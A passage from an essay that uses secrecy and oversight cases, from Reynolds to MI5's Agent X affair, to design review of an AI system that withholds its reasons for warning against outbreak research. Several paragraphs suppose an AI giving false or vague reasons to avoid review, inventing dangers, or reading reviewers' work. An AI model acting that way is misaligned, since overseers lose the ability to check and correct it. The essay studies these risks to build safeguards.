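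A board that Brennan appointed was more sympathetic to the five. The *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (CIA, 2014) noted that nobody had signed a final agreement about access, that everyone who logged in saw a warning to expect no privacy, and that committee staff had sometimes asked CIA employees to look for documents on the committee's side of the network. One person responsible for the January searches had told colleagues that this was "not a fishing expedition". The board found that the security office had improperly read only five emails, none of them substantive, and recommended no discipline.

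The board's account makes it less likely that the CIA was trying to spy on the committee's conclusions, but the arrangement was still a bad one, because the CIA owned the computers on which the committee's investigators kept their drafts and could look at them when it grew suspicious. If the ministry's reviewers had to read an AI's reasons on the developer's servers, the developer could see which passages they searched for and what they wrote. The AI might too, if it had access to the same system. It would be safer to give the reviewers a copy on a secure machine that neither the developer nor the AI controls.

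### Overseers whom the executive can remove

The president cannot dismiss a senator, but he has more power over some other overseers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found few benefits from the NSA's collection of telephone records, uses secret material to review counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the three Democratic members of the five-seat board. That left one member, too few to open a new investigation or issue a report in the board's name.

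Two of the three dismissed members sued. The law that set up the board did not expressly say whether a president could remove members at will. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the telephone programme on the surveillance court, ruled that the removals were unlawful because Congress had meant the board to be independent of the officials it reviewed. An appeals court suspended his ruling that July, pending the government's appeal. Lawful or not, the dismissals stopped the board's work at once, and the lawsuit could not quickly restart it.

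Whistleblowers can tell the committees what an agency has left out, but their official route also goes through the executive branch. An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to the Intelligence Community Inspector General, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The inspector general then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven more days to pass it to the committees. The inspector general also reports regularly to the director on the office's own work (Intelligence Community Inspector General, *Semiannual Report*, 2026). The route is weakest when the complaint is about the director or the president.

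In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it by the seven-day deadline, after the Justice Department advised him that he did not have to. The inspector general then told the House committee that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, which turned what Pozen calls a deep secret into a shallow one. That was enough for members to demand the complaint, and they received it later that month.

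An engineer at an AI company who knew that a system's claim of danger was false would need a similar way to report this to the ministry, preferably without going through the company's management.

### Who decides that the duty to report applies

Some scholars want legislatures to hear about military AI much as they hear about covert action. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government notify a cleared legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an AI system to carry out offensive cyber operations without human approval of each one. The duty would cover operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The committee would learn the intended targets and the foreseeable damage, and could later publish a redacted finding.

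Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and found that at most one, the pair of American committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Australia's committee is barred from reviewing particular operations. Britain's may do so only if the prime minister agrees that the operation is no longer under way. The American committees would hear only about operations carried out under intelligence law. The military tells other committees within 48 hours about a mission to kill or capture someone, but it briefs them on cyber operations only once a quarter.

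The proposed duty to notify begins only when the government determines internally that the system meets certain conditions, including one on who bears command responsibility for it, so a government that never makes this determination doesn't have to notify anyone. Malik and colleagues call this the mechanism's "real vulnerability" and suggest attaching the duty to the decision to authorise the system, which the government has to make if it wants to use the system. They would let a minister postpone the committee's review while an operation continued, but only with stated reasons and only until the operation ended, as Canadian law already does for some reviews.

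The detention case suggests a second weakness. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed the system and judged its effects proportionate, but would not include the evidence. The Senate's leaders received similar assurances for years. Malik and colleagues hope to discourage false assurances by letting the committee question the technical staff in private, since a false story is hard to maintain under repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea. Questioning would probably work better if the committee had read the technical records first, as the Senate's staff had by 2009.

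The ministry faces the same problem if it relies on its AI system to say when it is withholding a reason. A system that gives a harmless false reason instead would never trigger a review. The ministry could have a reviewer examine every recommendation to close a laboratory, along with a random sample of less drastic advice, whether or not the system says it is withholding anything.

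## When judges accept a secrecy claim without reading the evidence

Someone who sues the American government can usually demand relevant documents, and a judge can enforce the demand. The state secrets privilege lets the government refuse if disclosure would endanger national security. A judge who doubts the claim may ask to read the documents in private, but in the leading case the Supreme Court said that judges sometimes shouldn't. The Court accepted the government's claim without reading the report in dispute. When the report became public decades later, it contained almost nothing about the secret the government had said it was protecting.

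### A crashed bomber and a "reasonable danger"

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) recounts that the Air Force first relied on a general regulation that kept such reports private. The Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission" only after the trial judge rejected this argument. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified.

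The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents so he could decide for himself. When it refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000. The Third Circuit appeals court agreed with him. *Testimony of Louis Fisher* (Fisher, 2008), a statement to the Senate by a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, quotes the appeals court's warning that officials might soon withhold records "merely because they might be embarrassing to government officers".

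The Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three. It held that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then asks whether the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. If they do, the judge should not insist on reading it, even alone in chambers.

The Court borrowed this compromise from the right against self-incrimination. A witness cannot prove that an answer would incriminate him without giving it, so judges look at the question and its setting instead. When the government claims secrecy, judges probe harder if the other side badly needs the evidence. But once a judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need overrides the privilege. The justices thought the widows' need was slight because the widows had not accepted the offer to question the survivors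 and nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the crash.

The justices had some reason for caution, since they ruled three months before the execution of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. But they inferred the report's contents from what the plane had been doing. Fisher objects that a judge who may not see a document must rely on the government's description of it, and that showing it to one judge in private is hardly disclosure.

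The "reasonable danger" test would be almost useless in the health ministry's case. Everyone agrees that research on outbreaks can be dangerous, so an AI system's unsound claims would pass the test as easily as its sound ones. An official who put the chance that the advice was sound at 31% before applying the test would still put it at about 31% afterwards.

Under the trial judge's approach, the government could keep its secret but would lose the case and pay $225,000, so it had a reason to claim secrecy only when the secret was worth that much. The Supreme Court removed this deterrent. Prosecutors face a similar choice in criminal trials, where they may have to disclose evidence or drop the charges, but the Court declined to extend that rule to civil cases in which the government is the defendant. A ministry could make refusals costly for an AI vendor, perhaps by withholding part of its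 fee until a reviewer had seen the reasons. It couldn't simply rule against the AI, as the judge ruled against the Air Force, because the warning might be true.

### What the accident report contained

Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father, the engineer Albert Palya, died in the crash. In February 2000 she typed "B29 + accident" into a search engine and found a website selling old Air Force crash reports, by then public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*, she paid $63 for 220 pages and some photographs. The report mentioned that secret equipment had been removed from the crash site but did not describe her father's project. It also described a series of mistakes. Maintenance staff had not fitted heat shields meant to reduce the risk of engine fires, and the pilot had shut down the wrong engine.

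After the 1953 ruling, the widows settled for $170,000, about 75% of the original award. Loether and members of the other two families later sued for the difference plus interest, arguing that the government had defrauded the courts. The Third Circuit, which had once sided with the widows, rejected this claim in 2005.

In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) explained why a unanimous panel of three judges refused to reopen the case. Because the case had reached the Supreme Court, the families had to show that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud that was aimed at the court and deceived it. Because they accused officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements had no reasonable truthful reading. The Secretary had objected to disclosing the plane's confidential equipment and "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance".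 The families took "its" to mean the equipment, but Aldisert took it to mean the aircraft and noted that the widows' lawyers had read it that way in their Supreme Court brief. The Secretary's statement could therefore be read as truthful, since a report on why a B-29 caught fire contained information about how B-29s performed.

Aldisert also listed three details that might have been sensitive: the name of the electronics squadron, the need for a plane that could drop bombs, and the need for one that could fly at 20,000 feet or more. He did not decide whether they were, and he thought it nearly impossible to know, fifty years later, what would have interested a Soviet spy. Fisher replies that newspaper readers knew about the altitude and the secret equipment the day after the crash, and that a judge could have blacked out the three details and given the widows the rest.

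The government made other arguments in *Herring v. United States*, the Department of Justice's brief opposing a further appeal. A lower court had thought the report's account of the B-29's mechanical faults and their remedies could have helped an enemy. The widows had apparently questioned the survivors after the 1953 ruling and then chosen to settle. The government had also devoted only a few pages of its original Supreme Court brief to military secrets, which makes it less likely that officials had lied to establish the privilege. The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal in May 2006.

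Fisher and Aldisert could both be right, because they were answering different questions. A judge who had read the report in 1950 would probably have released most of it, as Fisher argues. Aldisert had to decide whether officials had provably lied, and their wording made that very hard to show. In Nieman Watchdog's *The state secrets privilege is too easy to abuse*, Fisher himself observes that the Secretary never clearly said that the report mentioned the secret equipment. The justices had assumed that it did. The government's lawyer, Theodore Olson, used the lack of a clear statement in the government's defence in 2003.

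An AI system can also make a secrecy claim that is too vague to disprove, for example that an explanation "could contribute to an outbreak". The ministry should ask for a more specific claim, such as that the explanation contains a laboratory step that no published paper describes. A reviewer could check that claim now, or an auditor could in ten years.

The government came to invoke the privilege more often after *Reynolds*. The Los Angeles Times counted five uses between 1953 and 1970 and 50 between 1970 and 1994. The privilege also came to cover more than single documents. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a judge may have to dismiss a whole lawsuit if continuing it would create an unacceptable risk of exposing secrets.

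### The wrong boxes on a form

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was the victim of a much simpler mistake. In November 2004 an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, filled in a form nominating her for several terrorist watchlists. The form told him to tick the lists she should *not* be on. He ticked the ones he wanted her on, including one for extra screening at airports, and left the no-fly list blank. This put her on the no-fly list and kept her off the lists he had chosen.

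The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014) describes what followed. On 2 January 2005, police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport and held her in a cell for about two hours. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. The airline let her fly the next day, but the State Department revoked her student visa that month, and in March she could not board a flight from Malaysia back to the United States.

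The officials who acted on the watchlist knew very little about why Ibrahim was on it. The appeals court's 2019 opinion, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, quotes a visa official with a stack of cases that included hers. He wrote that the cases contained "virtually no derogatory information", but that he would treat the existence of an investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible. Ibrahim used the official complaints procedure and waited almost a year for a letter that did not tell her whether she was on any list.

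She sued in January 2006. Two weeks later a government agent asked for her to be removed from all watchlists, noting that she had "no nexus to terrorism". The government fought the case for eight years. It argued repeatedly that she had no right to sue, and it resisted her requests for evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege, a separate privilege for law enforcement records, and a legal category called sensitive security information. The appeals court wrote that the government had known of the mistake from the start, but the trial judge, William Alsup, found that Kelley himself did not learn of it until his deposition in September 2013. Officials clearly knew early on that she was harmless, but it is less clear when anyone noticed the mistake on the form.

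Unlike the justices in *Reynolds*, Alsup read the disputed documents one by one, mostly in private with only the government's side present. He upheld the state secrets claim for nearly all the classified documents but rejected most of the other secrecy claims, and he ordered the government to disclose her history on the watchlists. In May 2013 the government admitted that it had put her on the no-fly list by mistake. Her lawyers learned how the mistake happened when they questioned Kelley that September, over the government's objections. The evidence of the error had never been a state secret, but it would have stayed hidden if the judge had accepted all the claims together.

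The government had assured Alsup that neither side could rely on evidence the government withheld as secret. Shortly before the trial, it reversed itself and asked him to dismiss the case, arguing that the secrets were central to it. He refused and held the trial in December 2013 without any classified information, though he reluctantly cleared the courtroom at least ten times to protect other material. Ibrahim could not get a visa to attend. Her daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, could not board her flight because of another government error.

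At the trial the government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat and never had been. Alsup ruled for her in January 2014 and ordered the government to correct its records. In the *Public Notice and Summary of Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014), he said he thought the whole judgment should be public, but he sealed it until April so that the government could appeal. The version released in February blacked out his entire finding about the daughter, according to Papers, Please! (2014), a website that campaigns for freedom to travel.

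Some of the government's reasons stayed secret even after Ibrahim won. In 2009 the government had put her back on its central watchlist, though not the no-fly list, under a secret exception to its usual standard of suspicion. It said that the exception and its reasons for using it were state secrets. She was still on the central list and unable to return when the appeals court issued its opinion in 2019.

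This may be the closest human parallel to an AI recommendation with hidden reasons. One person entered a judgement into a system, other agencies acted on the output, and each could assume that somebody else had seen the reasons. A review of Kelley's reasons alone might have missed the error, because he did have some for suspecting her, though none for stopping her flying. An AI system could likewise find a modest risk in a project, misread the options the ministry gave it and recommend closing the laboratory. The ministry's virologist should therefore see the recommendation next to the reasoning, and say whether the danger justifies that action.

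### Saying it three times

The United States had held Huzaifa Parhat, a Uyghur from China, at Guantánamo Bay since 2002. A military tribunal decided he was an enemy combatant because of his alleged links to a Uyghur group that it said was associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In *Parhat v. Gates* (June 2008), the federal appeals court in Washington read the classified evidence and found it insufficient to support the tribunal's decision.

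The intelligence documents said that crucial events had "reportedly" happened or were suspected, without identifying who had reported or suspected them, or on what basis. Parhat argued that some of the claims might have come from the Chinese government, which had its own reasons for calling Uyghurs terrorists. The government replied that several documents made the same assertions. Judge Merrick Garland, quoting Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, answered that saying something three times does not make it true. The documents might all have drawn on one source.

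Garland required the government to present its assertions in a form, or with enough additional information, that would let the tribunal and the court assess their reliability. He did not demand the name of every informant, and he accepted that the government might be able to meet this requirement while protecting a sensitive source. The court told the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing. Parhat went to Bermuda in 2009.

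The ministry's position is closer to *Parhat* than to *Reynolds*. In *Reynolds*, the widows wanted evidence from a defendant that would have preferred not to be sued, whereas in *Parhat* the government needed its evidence to justify holding a man prisoner. An AI system that recommends closing a laboratory is also asking someone to act, so it seems fair to expect it to supply enough information to support the request.

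Some of that information would be safe to give to officials. The system could state which parts of its argument came from published experiments and which were its own inference, how confident it was in each, and whether anyone had tested the crucial step. If it cited five papers, it could say whether they reported independent experiments or repeated one result. A virologist would still have to check these answers, since a system that invented a danger could invent them too. But false answers about sources are easier to catch than a false, unsupported claim of danger.

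### The deportation flights of March 2025

Sometimes a judge can get around a secrecy claim. On 15 March 2025, in *J.G.G. v. Trump*, Judge James Boasberg ordered the Trump administration not to deport a group of Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. Planes carrying some of them landed in El Salvador after his order. He asked when the flights had left and how many people they had carried, and he was willing to receive the answers under seal.

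The administration invoked the state secrets privilege on 24 March, submitting declarations from cabinet members about the harm to diplomacy and national security. It told Boasberg that he already had all the facts he needed. He was openly sceptical. The administration had not previously claimed that the details were even classified, and officials in both countries had publicised the flights, with video of the prisoners arriving.

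In April the judge found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, using the public record instead of the withheld details. Higher courts then took up the dispute. By that time the Supreme Court had lifted his original order, ruling that the Venezuelans should have sued where the government was holding them.

Boasberg compared the secrecy claim with what officials had already made public. The ministry could try the same test with little effort, but it would be less decisive for an outbreak method. Repeating a flight time that newspapers have printed does very little harm, whereas pointing out a dangerous combination of papers can do harm even when each paper is public.

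### A European rule for trade secrets

European law does not let a party decide its own secrecy claim, at least for some commercial secrets. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet declined to explain it fully, citing trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

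The court held that the EU's data protection law entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a firm actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved.

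Under *Reynolds*, a convincing description of the danger can stop the judge from reading the document, whereas the European rule requires a party that claims secrecy to give the document to the judge. Under that rule, an AI company that withheld a model's reasoning to protect itself from competitors would have to show it to somebody.

The ruling would not directly help the ministry, because it covers automated decisions about individuals that use their personal data, and a warning about a virus is not such a decision. EU law also lets governments restrict this right to protect national or public security. Even if lawmakers extended the rule to claims of danger, handing over the information would risk leaking a method for causing an outbreak, which could kill people who had no part in the dispute. A leaked credit formula would only cost one firm some money. The authority would need a secure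 room and very few readers, and it might reasonably decide to show the affected scientists nothing. It also could not order a system to provide an explanation that the system was unable to give.

Judges might not understand what they received, either. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that American courts have long coped with expert agencies by requiring reasons and a written record. When courts do examine the substance of a decision, he argues, they often ask whether it is plausible, not whether it is correct. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and that judges defer to agencies that have audited their systems to a set standard. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", so judges could hardly examine every decision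 from scratch.

Such a dossier would contain no dangerous biology, and it could show the ministry how often its system had raised false alarms about familiar risks. It would be weaker evidence about a danger nobody had seen before. Someone would have to read the explanation itself to assess that danger, and a judge who read it alone would hear no argument against it.

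## Lawyers who see the evidence for someone who may not: special advocates in Britain and Canada

A special advocate, a lawyer cleared to read evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it, could make that argument. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 and Canada in 2008. In the most revealing British case, which concerned an informant for MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, the advocates asked almost exactly the right questions and got false answers. The truth came out nearly three years later because a journalist had recorded a phone call.

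### Two versions of one case

In a British closed material procedure, the government prepares two versions of its case. The excluded person and his ordinary lawyers get the open version. Only the judge, the government's side and the special advocate may read the closed version, which contains the sensitive evidence.

While the advocate has only the open version, she can talk freely to the client and his lawyers. She tries to learn everything that might matter, without knowing what the secret evidence is about. Once she has the closed version, she may not discuss the case with the client unless the court approves the message, and the government can object before the court decides. He can still write to her, but she may only acknowledge the letter. Advocates have seldom asked permission to question a client, partly because the request would show the government how they plan to argue.

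She then tries to get parts of the closed evidence moved into the open version, in full or as a gist. If the judge agrees, the government has to disclose the material or stop relying on it. She challenges the remaining secret evidence at a hearing that the client does not attend, where she can cross-examine the government's witnesses. The judge may then write both an open judgment and a secret one.

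The client cannot sack the special advocate or find out what she said on his behalf. By law she represents his interests but is "not responsible to" him.

### From deportation to damages

Britain took the idea from Canada. In the early 1990s the British government wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a threat to national security. He could put his case only to a panel of three advisers, without a lawyer and with only an outline of the allegations. The panel's advice to the Home Secretary was secret and not binding. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was no substitute for a court. It accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret, but it had heard that in Canada a security-cleared lawyer questioned the witnesses in such cases.

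Parliament set up a special immigration court with special advocates the following year, and in 2005 it extended the system to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. Canada dropped its own version from deportation cases in 2002.

When former Guantánamo prisoners sued the government over their mistreatment, the UK Supreme Court held in *Al Rawi* (2011) that only Parliament could extend the closed procedure to ordinary lawsuits. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013, which lets a judge allow closed hearings in a civil case if disclosure would damage national security and closing the hearings would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.

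Under the American state secrets privilege, neither side can use the secret evidence, whereas the 2013 Act lets a judge decide the case on evidence that one side has never seen. This allows some claims to proceed that an American court would dismiss, but it also lets the government win with evidence that its opponent might have disproved. Lord Kerr warned in *Al Rawi* that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

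### How much the client must be told

The advocate can do little for a client who does not know what to tell her. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *AF (No 3)* (2009), a control order case, that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The government could still hide its sources and much of the detail. But a hearing was unfair if the suspect was told only general assertions and the judge relied decisively on secret evidence, however strong that evidence was. In at least two of the cases, the Home Secretary then dropped the order instead of disclosing more.

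The rule does not cover every case. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation, and he sued the Home Office for discrimination. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held, with only Lord Kerr dissenting, that he had no automatic right to the same minimum of information, because he was seeking compensation and his liberty was not at stake. The Court of Appeal had already refused to apply the rule to appeals against deportation on security grounds, although deportation can matter to a person far more than a curfew.

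The health ministry could place a closed laboratory on either side of that line. If it gave the scientists a gist of the AI's reasons, it would have to choose how much to include.

| Gist for the scientists | What they could answer | What a hostile reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The research could help cause an outbreak | Only that they disagree | Which laboratory to watch |
| The danger lies in the second of three planned experiments | That they have dropped that experiment, or could | Which experiment to study |
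| The danger depends on combining one step with one published paper | That they tried the step and it failed | Most of the method |

The second gist may be enough to save the laboratory, if the scientists can do without the experiment. Only the third would let them expose a mistaken warning, and it is hardly safer to share than the full explanation. A Home Secretary who finds a gist too dangerous to disclose can drop the control order and have the suspect watched instead. The ministry could drop the closure, but if the warning was true, it would risk an outbreak to keep the method secret.

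### What the advocates say about it

Special advocates have been among the procedure's harshest critics. In 2011, when the government proposed extending it, 57 of them signed a response calling closed hearings inherently unfair. They complained that they could not speak to their clients and, in practice, could not call their own witnesses or experts.

Special advocates have still won cases. In 2004 the special immigration court ordered the release of a Libyan known as M because it found that the government had no reasonable grounds to suspect him of links to terrorism. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Two years later, it emerged that the Home Office had linked the same false passport to different men in two cases, because one special advocate happened to be working on both. No client could have noticed it, and a ministry that appointed a new advocate for each of its AI's warnings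 would lose this chance to catch contradictions between them.

Ministers reported five applications for closed hearings in the first year of the 2013 Act. The Act required an independent review of its first five years, which ended in June 2018, but the review by Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, did not appear until November 2022. Advocates had complained of poor administrative support and of trouble finding earlier secret judgments. Ouseley recommended keeping the procedure and improving training and support. His view and theirs are compatible, since a closed hearing can be unfair and still be better than no hearing. Nobody seems to have measured how often an advocate changes the result, which would be hard because the evidence needed to check is secret.

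### Agent X

In late 2021 the BBC planned a programme about a man known in court as X, a violent extremist and MI5 informant who had abused two partners. To terrorise one of the women, known as Beth, he had told her that he worked for MI5. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, went to the High Court in January 2022 to stop the broadcast.

MI5 neither confirms nor denies that anyone is its informant. If it denied the false rumours, its silence about the true ones would identify the real informants, and somebody might kill them. The policy is a deliberate defence against this unravelling, which economists described in the 1980s.

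A deputy director with 18 years' service, "Witness A", told the court in a written statement that MI5 had kept to this policy when talking to the BBC in June 2020. This was untrue. MI5's head of communications, "Officer 2", had phoned the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone and told him that X was an informant, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a story. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025) explain in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, the High Court judgment on the affair, that the false statement helped persuade the judge to allow a closed procedure and affected which evidence he withheld from the BBC. The court was therefore withholding from the BBC a fact that MI5 had already told the BBC's reporter.

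De Simone read the statement and replied that it did not match his recollection "in various respects". He did not say which. The two special advocates, Zubair Ahmad and Dominic Lewis, asked for MI5's notes of the conversations. The government's lawyers answered that there were none. They were still sure that MI5 had kept to its policy, because staff would have recorded any exception and because the BBC had not mentioned one.

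The advocates said they were surprised and sent eleven more questions. They asked whether notes had ever existed, what Witness A was relying on, how confident he was, and whether the people who had spoken to De Simone could make statements. The answers arrived after the hearing on the closed procedure and five days before the main one. The lawyers wrote that nobody had made notes and that no policy required them. They said Witness A had "a high degree of confidence" after talking to the officer concerned, and that statements from anyone else would be neither necessary nor proportionate. In fact, Officer 2 had almost certainly made notes, and MI5's media policy required staff to write up every contact with journalists.

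De Simone could easily have settled the matter, but the advocates were not allowed to tell him what MI5 had said. The exchange was closed, and he saw none of it until March 2025. MI5's side was therefore using the BBC's silence as evidence in an argument the BBC did not know about.

### The watchdog and the recording

A second overseer had better evidence than the advocates. In August 2022 inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which supervises MI5's use of informants, found a document authorising Officer 2 to tell De Simone about X if necessary. Their draft report of February 2023 concluded that Officer 2 had told him. MI5 denied it, and in March 2024 IPCO accepted the denial and changed its report. MI5 did not tell the court that IPCO had initially disagreed with its evidence.

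MI5 had based its denial on the answers it had already given to the special advocates and the court, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). One officer's false account had reached the court, and MI5 then used its earlier answers to reassure the next overseer. The American judges in *Parhat* had worried about this sort of repetition.

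Beth had meanwhile sued MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. In June 2024 the tribunal let MI5 keep refusing to say whether X was its informant, and praised the "extensive lengths" to which MI5 had gone to uphold the policy.

That November De Simone told MI5 that the BBC intended to report the truth. The government's lawyers replied that MI5 stood by Witness A's entire account and invited De Simone to produce evidence. On 13 December members of MI5's legal team went to the BBC's headquarters and listened to a recording of one of the calls. Five days later the lawyers told the court that MI5's evidence might be wrong. De Simone's records eventually showed nine calls, one of them 45 minutes long, in which MI5 had also discussed five other people he was investigating.

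Carr and colleagues found that MI5 had misled the High Court, the tribunal, the special advocates and the commissioner. The advocates and the commissioner had suspected the truth from the documents, but once MI5 denied it, "neither could take the matter any further". The judges praised the advocates for helping to bring out the facts. The advocates' questions had put MI5's claims on record in enough detail for a recording to disprove them, but without that recording MI5 would probably still be making those claims.

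### A summary that left out the main point

An internal MI5 investigation and a separate review by an outside lawyer, Jonathan Jones, both concluded in April 2025 that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Jones reasonably argued that he could not see what anyone would gain by lying about a conversation when the other person might have notes or a recording. But neither inquiry had asked De Simone what was said, and Jones had not spoken to Officer 2 before reaching his conclusion.

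Jones wrote a closed report and an open version. He and a senior MI5 official assured the court that the open version was "fair and accurate", and the government opposed showing the closed one to the special advocates. The judges read both and disagreed with that assurance. The open version did not mention IPCO's investigation or that the commissioner had once concluded that MI5 had told the BBC about X. A gist can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and only someone who has read the original can tell. If an AI system or its developer gave the scientists a summary of the system's secret reasons, the ministry would need a cleared reader to compare the summary with the full text.

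### What the 2026 investigation found

The High Court asked for a new investigation, and Sir John Goldring, IPCO's deputy commissioner, led it. Relevant material was still turning up almost four years after the case began. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025) reported that Goldring's team had reviewed "a great many documents" beyond those the courts had received.

His report appeared in July 2026. According to IPCO, he found that the officer who told De Simone about X "knew throughout what he had done", and that others at MI5 also knew but let the false account persist. He also found that the officer had lacked proper authorisation, that MI5 officers had breached their duty of candour, and that the lawyers had not explained that duty to the people whose recollections went into the statements. The Centre for Women's Justice, which represented Beth, says in *CWJ responds to inspectorate's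 findings that MI5 'lied' to courts* that the report found at least one senior officer had lied repeatedly for years.

The consequences have been modest. The Justice Gap reported that MI5 settled Beth's claim in March 2026 with a private apology and a confidential payment, without admitting liability. *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek news report, mentions resignations and disciplinary proceedings. The Home Secretary promised closer oversight, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

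On 3 November the High Court decided not to bring contempt proceedings against MI5, its director general or any officer, because such proceedings would not be in the public interest. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the judges left the police free to pass a case to prosecutors. The legal commentator David Allen Green doubts that anyone will be prosecuted. In *Spies and judges*, he criticises the court's argument that a fine would take money from counterterrorism, pointing out that courts fine charities and water companies that could also have spent the money well. He has more sympathy for the court's point that it could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, which some of those concerned dispute.

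The tribunal's president had suggested a different remedy in July 2025. Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025) reports that he called for unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies were telling the truth. Such inspections would not require proof that anyone had lied, and they would be easy to adapt for overseeing an AI.

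### Canada

Canadian judges have had similar trouble with their country's intelligence agency, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). In 2007 a judge could still uphold the deportation of a suspected terrorist on secret evidence after hearing only the government's arguments about it. The Supreme Court of Canada struck this system down in *Charkaoui*. It held that a judge could not make up for the absence of someone who knew the evidence and could challenge the government's case, and it cited Britain's special advocates as one alternative. Parliament adopted special advocates in 2008.

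In 2008 a second judgment about the same man, Adil Charkaoui, required CSIS to keep its original interview notes, which it had been destroying as a matter of policy. Judges and special advocates could then compare the notes with the agency's summaries. When a judge ordered more disclosure in 2009, the government withdrew evidence instead, and the case against Charkaoui collapsed.

The special advocates had less success for Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian whom the government accused of links to al-Qaeda. But in 2009 a judge found that CSIS had given the court misleading information about an informant's lie-detector test, and in response he let the advocates see the informant's file. In *Harkat* (2014) the Supreme Court upheld both the special advocate system and the decision against Harkat. It held that the person must always learn enough to instruct his advocates, and that judges should be generous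 in letting the advocates communicate unless the government shows a real risk of harm. If the High Court in London had taken this approach, the advocates there might have been able to ask De Simone about his calls with MI5.

Special advocates do not take part when CSIS applies for a surveillance warrant. In 2013 the Federal Court found that CSIS had breached its duty of candour by obtaining warrants without revealing that it would ask foreign agencies to help watch Canadians abroad. The judge became suspicious after reading a public report by the watchdog for a different agency. In 2020 Justice Patrick Gleeson found that CSIS had breached the duty again by not telling the court that it had probably broken the law to get information it used in warrant applications, for example by paying people involved in terrorism.

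Gleeson recommended an outside review, which another watchdog completed in 2022, but he did not punish anyone. The order in Harkat's case seems a more useful response, because CSIS lost some of its secrecy where it had abused the court's trust. A ministry could write a similar rule into its contract with an AI company, so that if a system gives one false account of its reasons, reviewers get deeper access to the system and its records.

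### Whom an advocate against an AI would represent

The scientists are the obvious clients. Patients their research might have helped also have an interest in keeping the laboratory open, but they may not know about the case, so the ministry would have to tell the advocate to speak for them too. People who might die in an outbreak have the opposite interest, and the AI system is already arguing for them.

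Unlike the virologist, who has to be neutral, an advocate should look for whatever is wrong with the warning, even if she thinks it is right. Appointing both would catch more errors but would also give the dangerous method to at least one more person. If the ministry could trust only one reader, it should probably choose the virologist, because a lawyer without scientific help might not be able to tell a real method from an invented one.

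### What she would need to know

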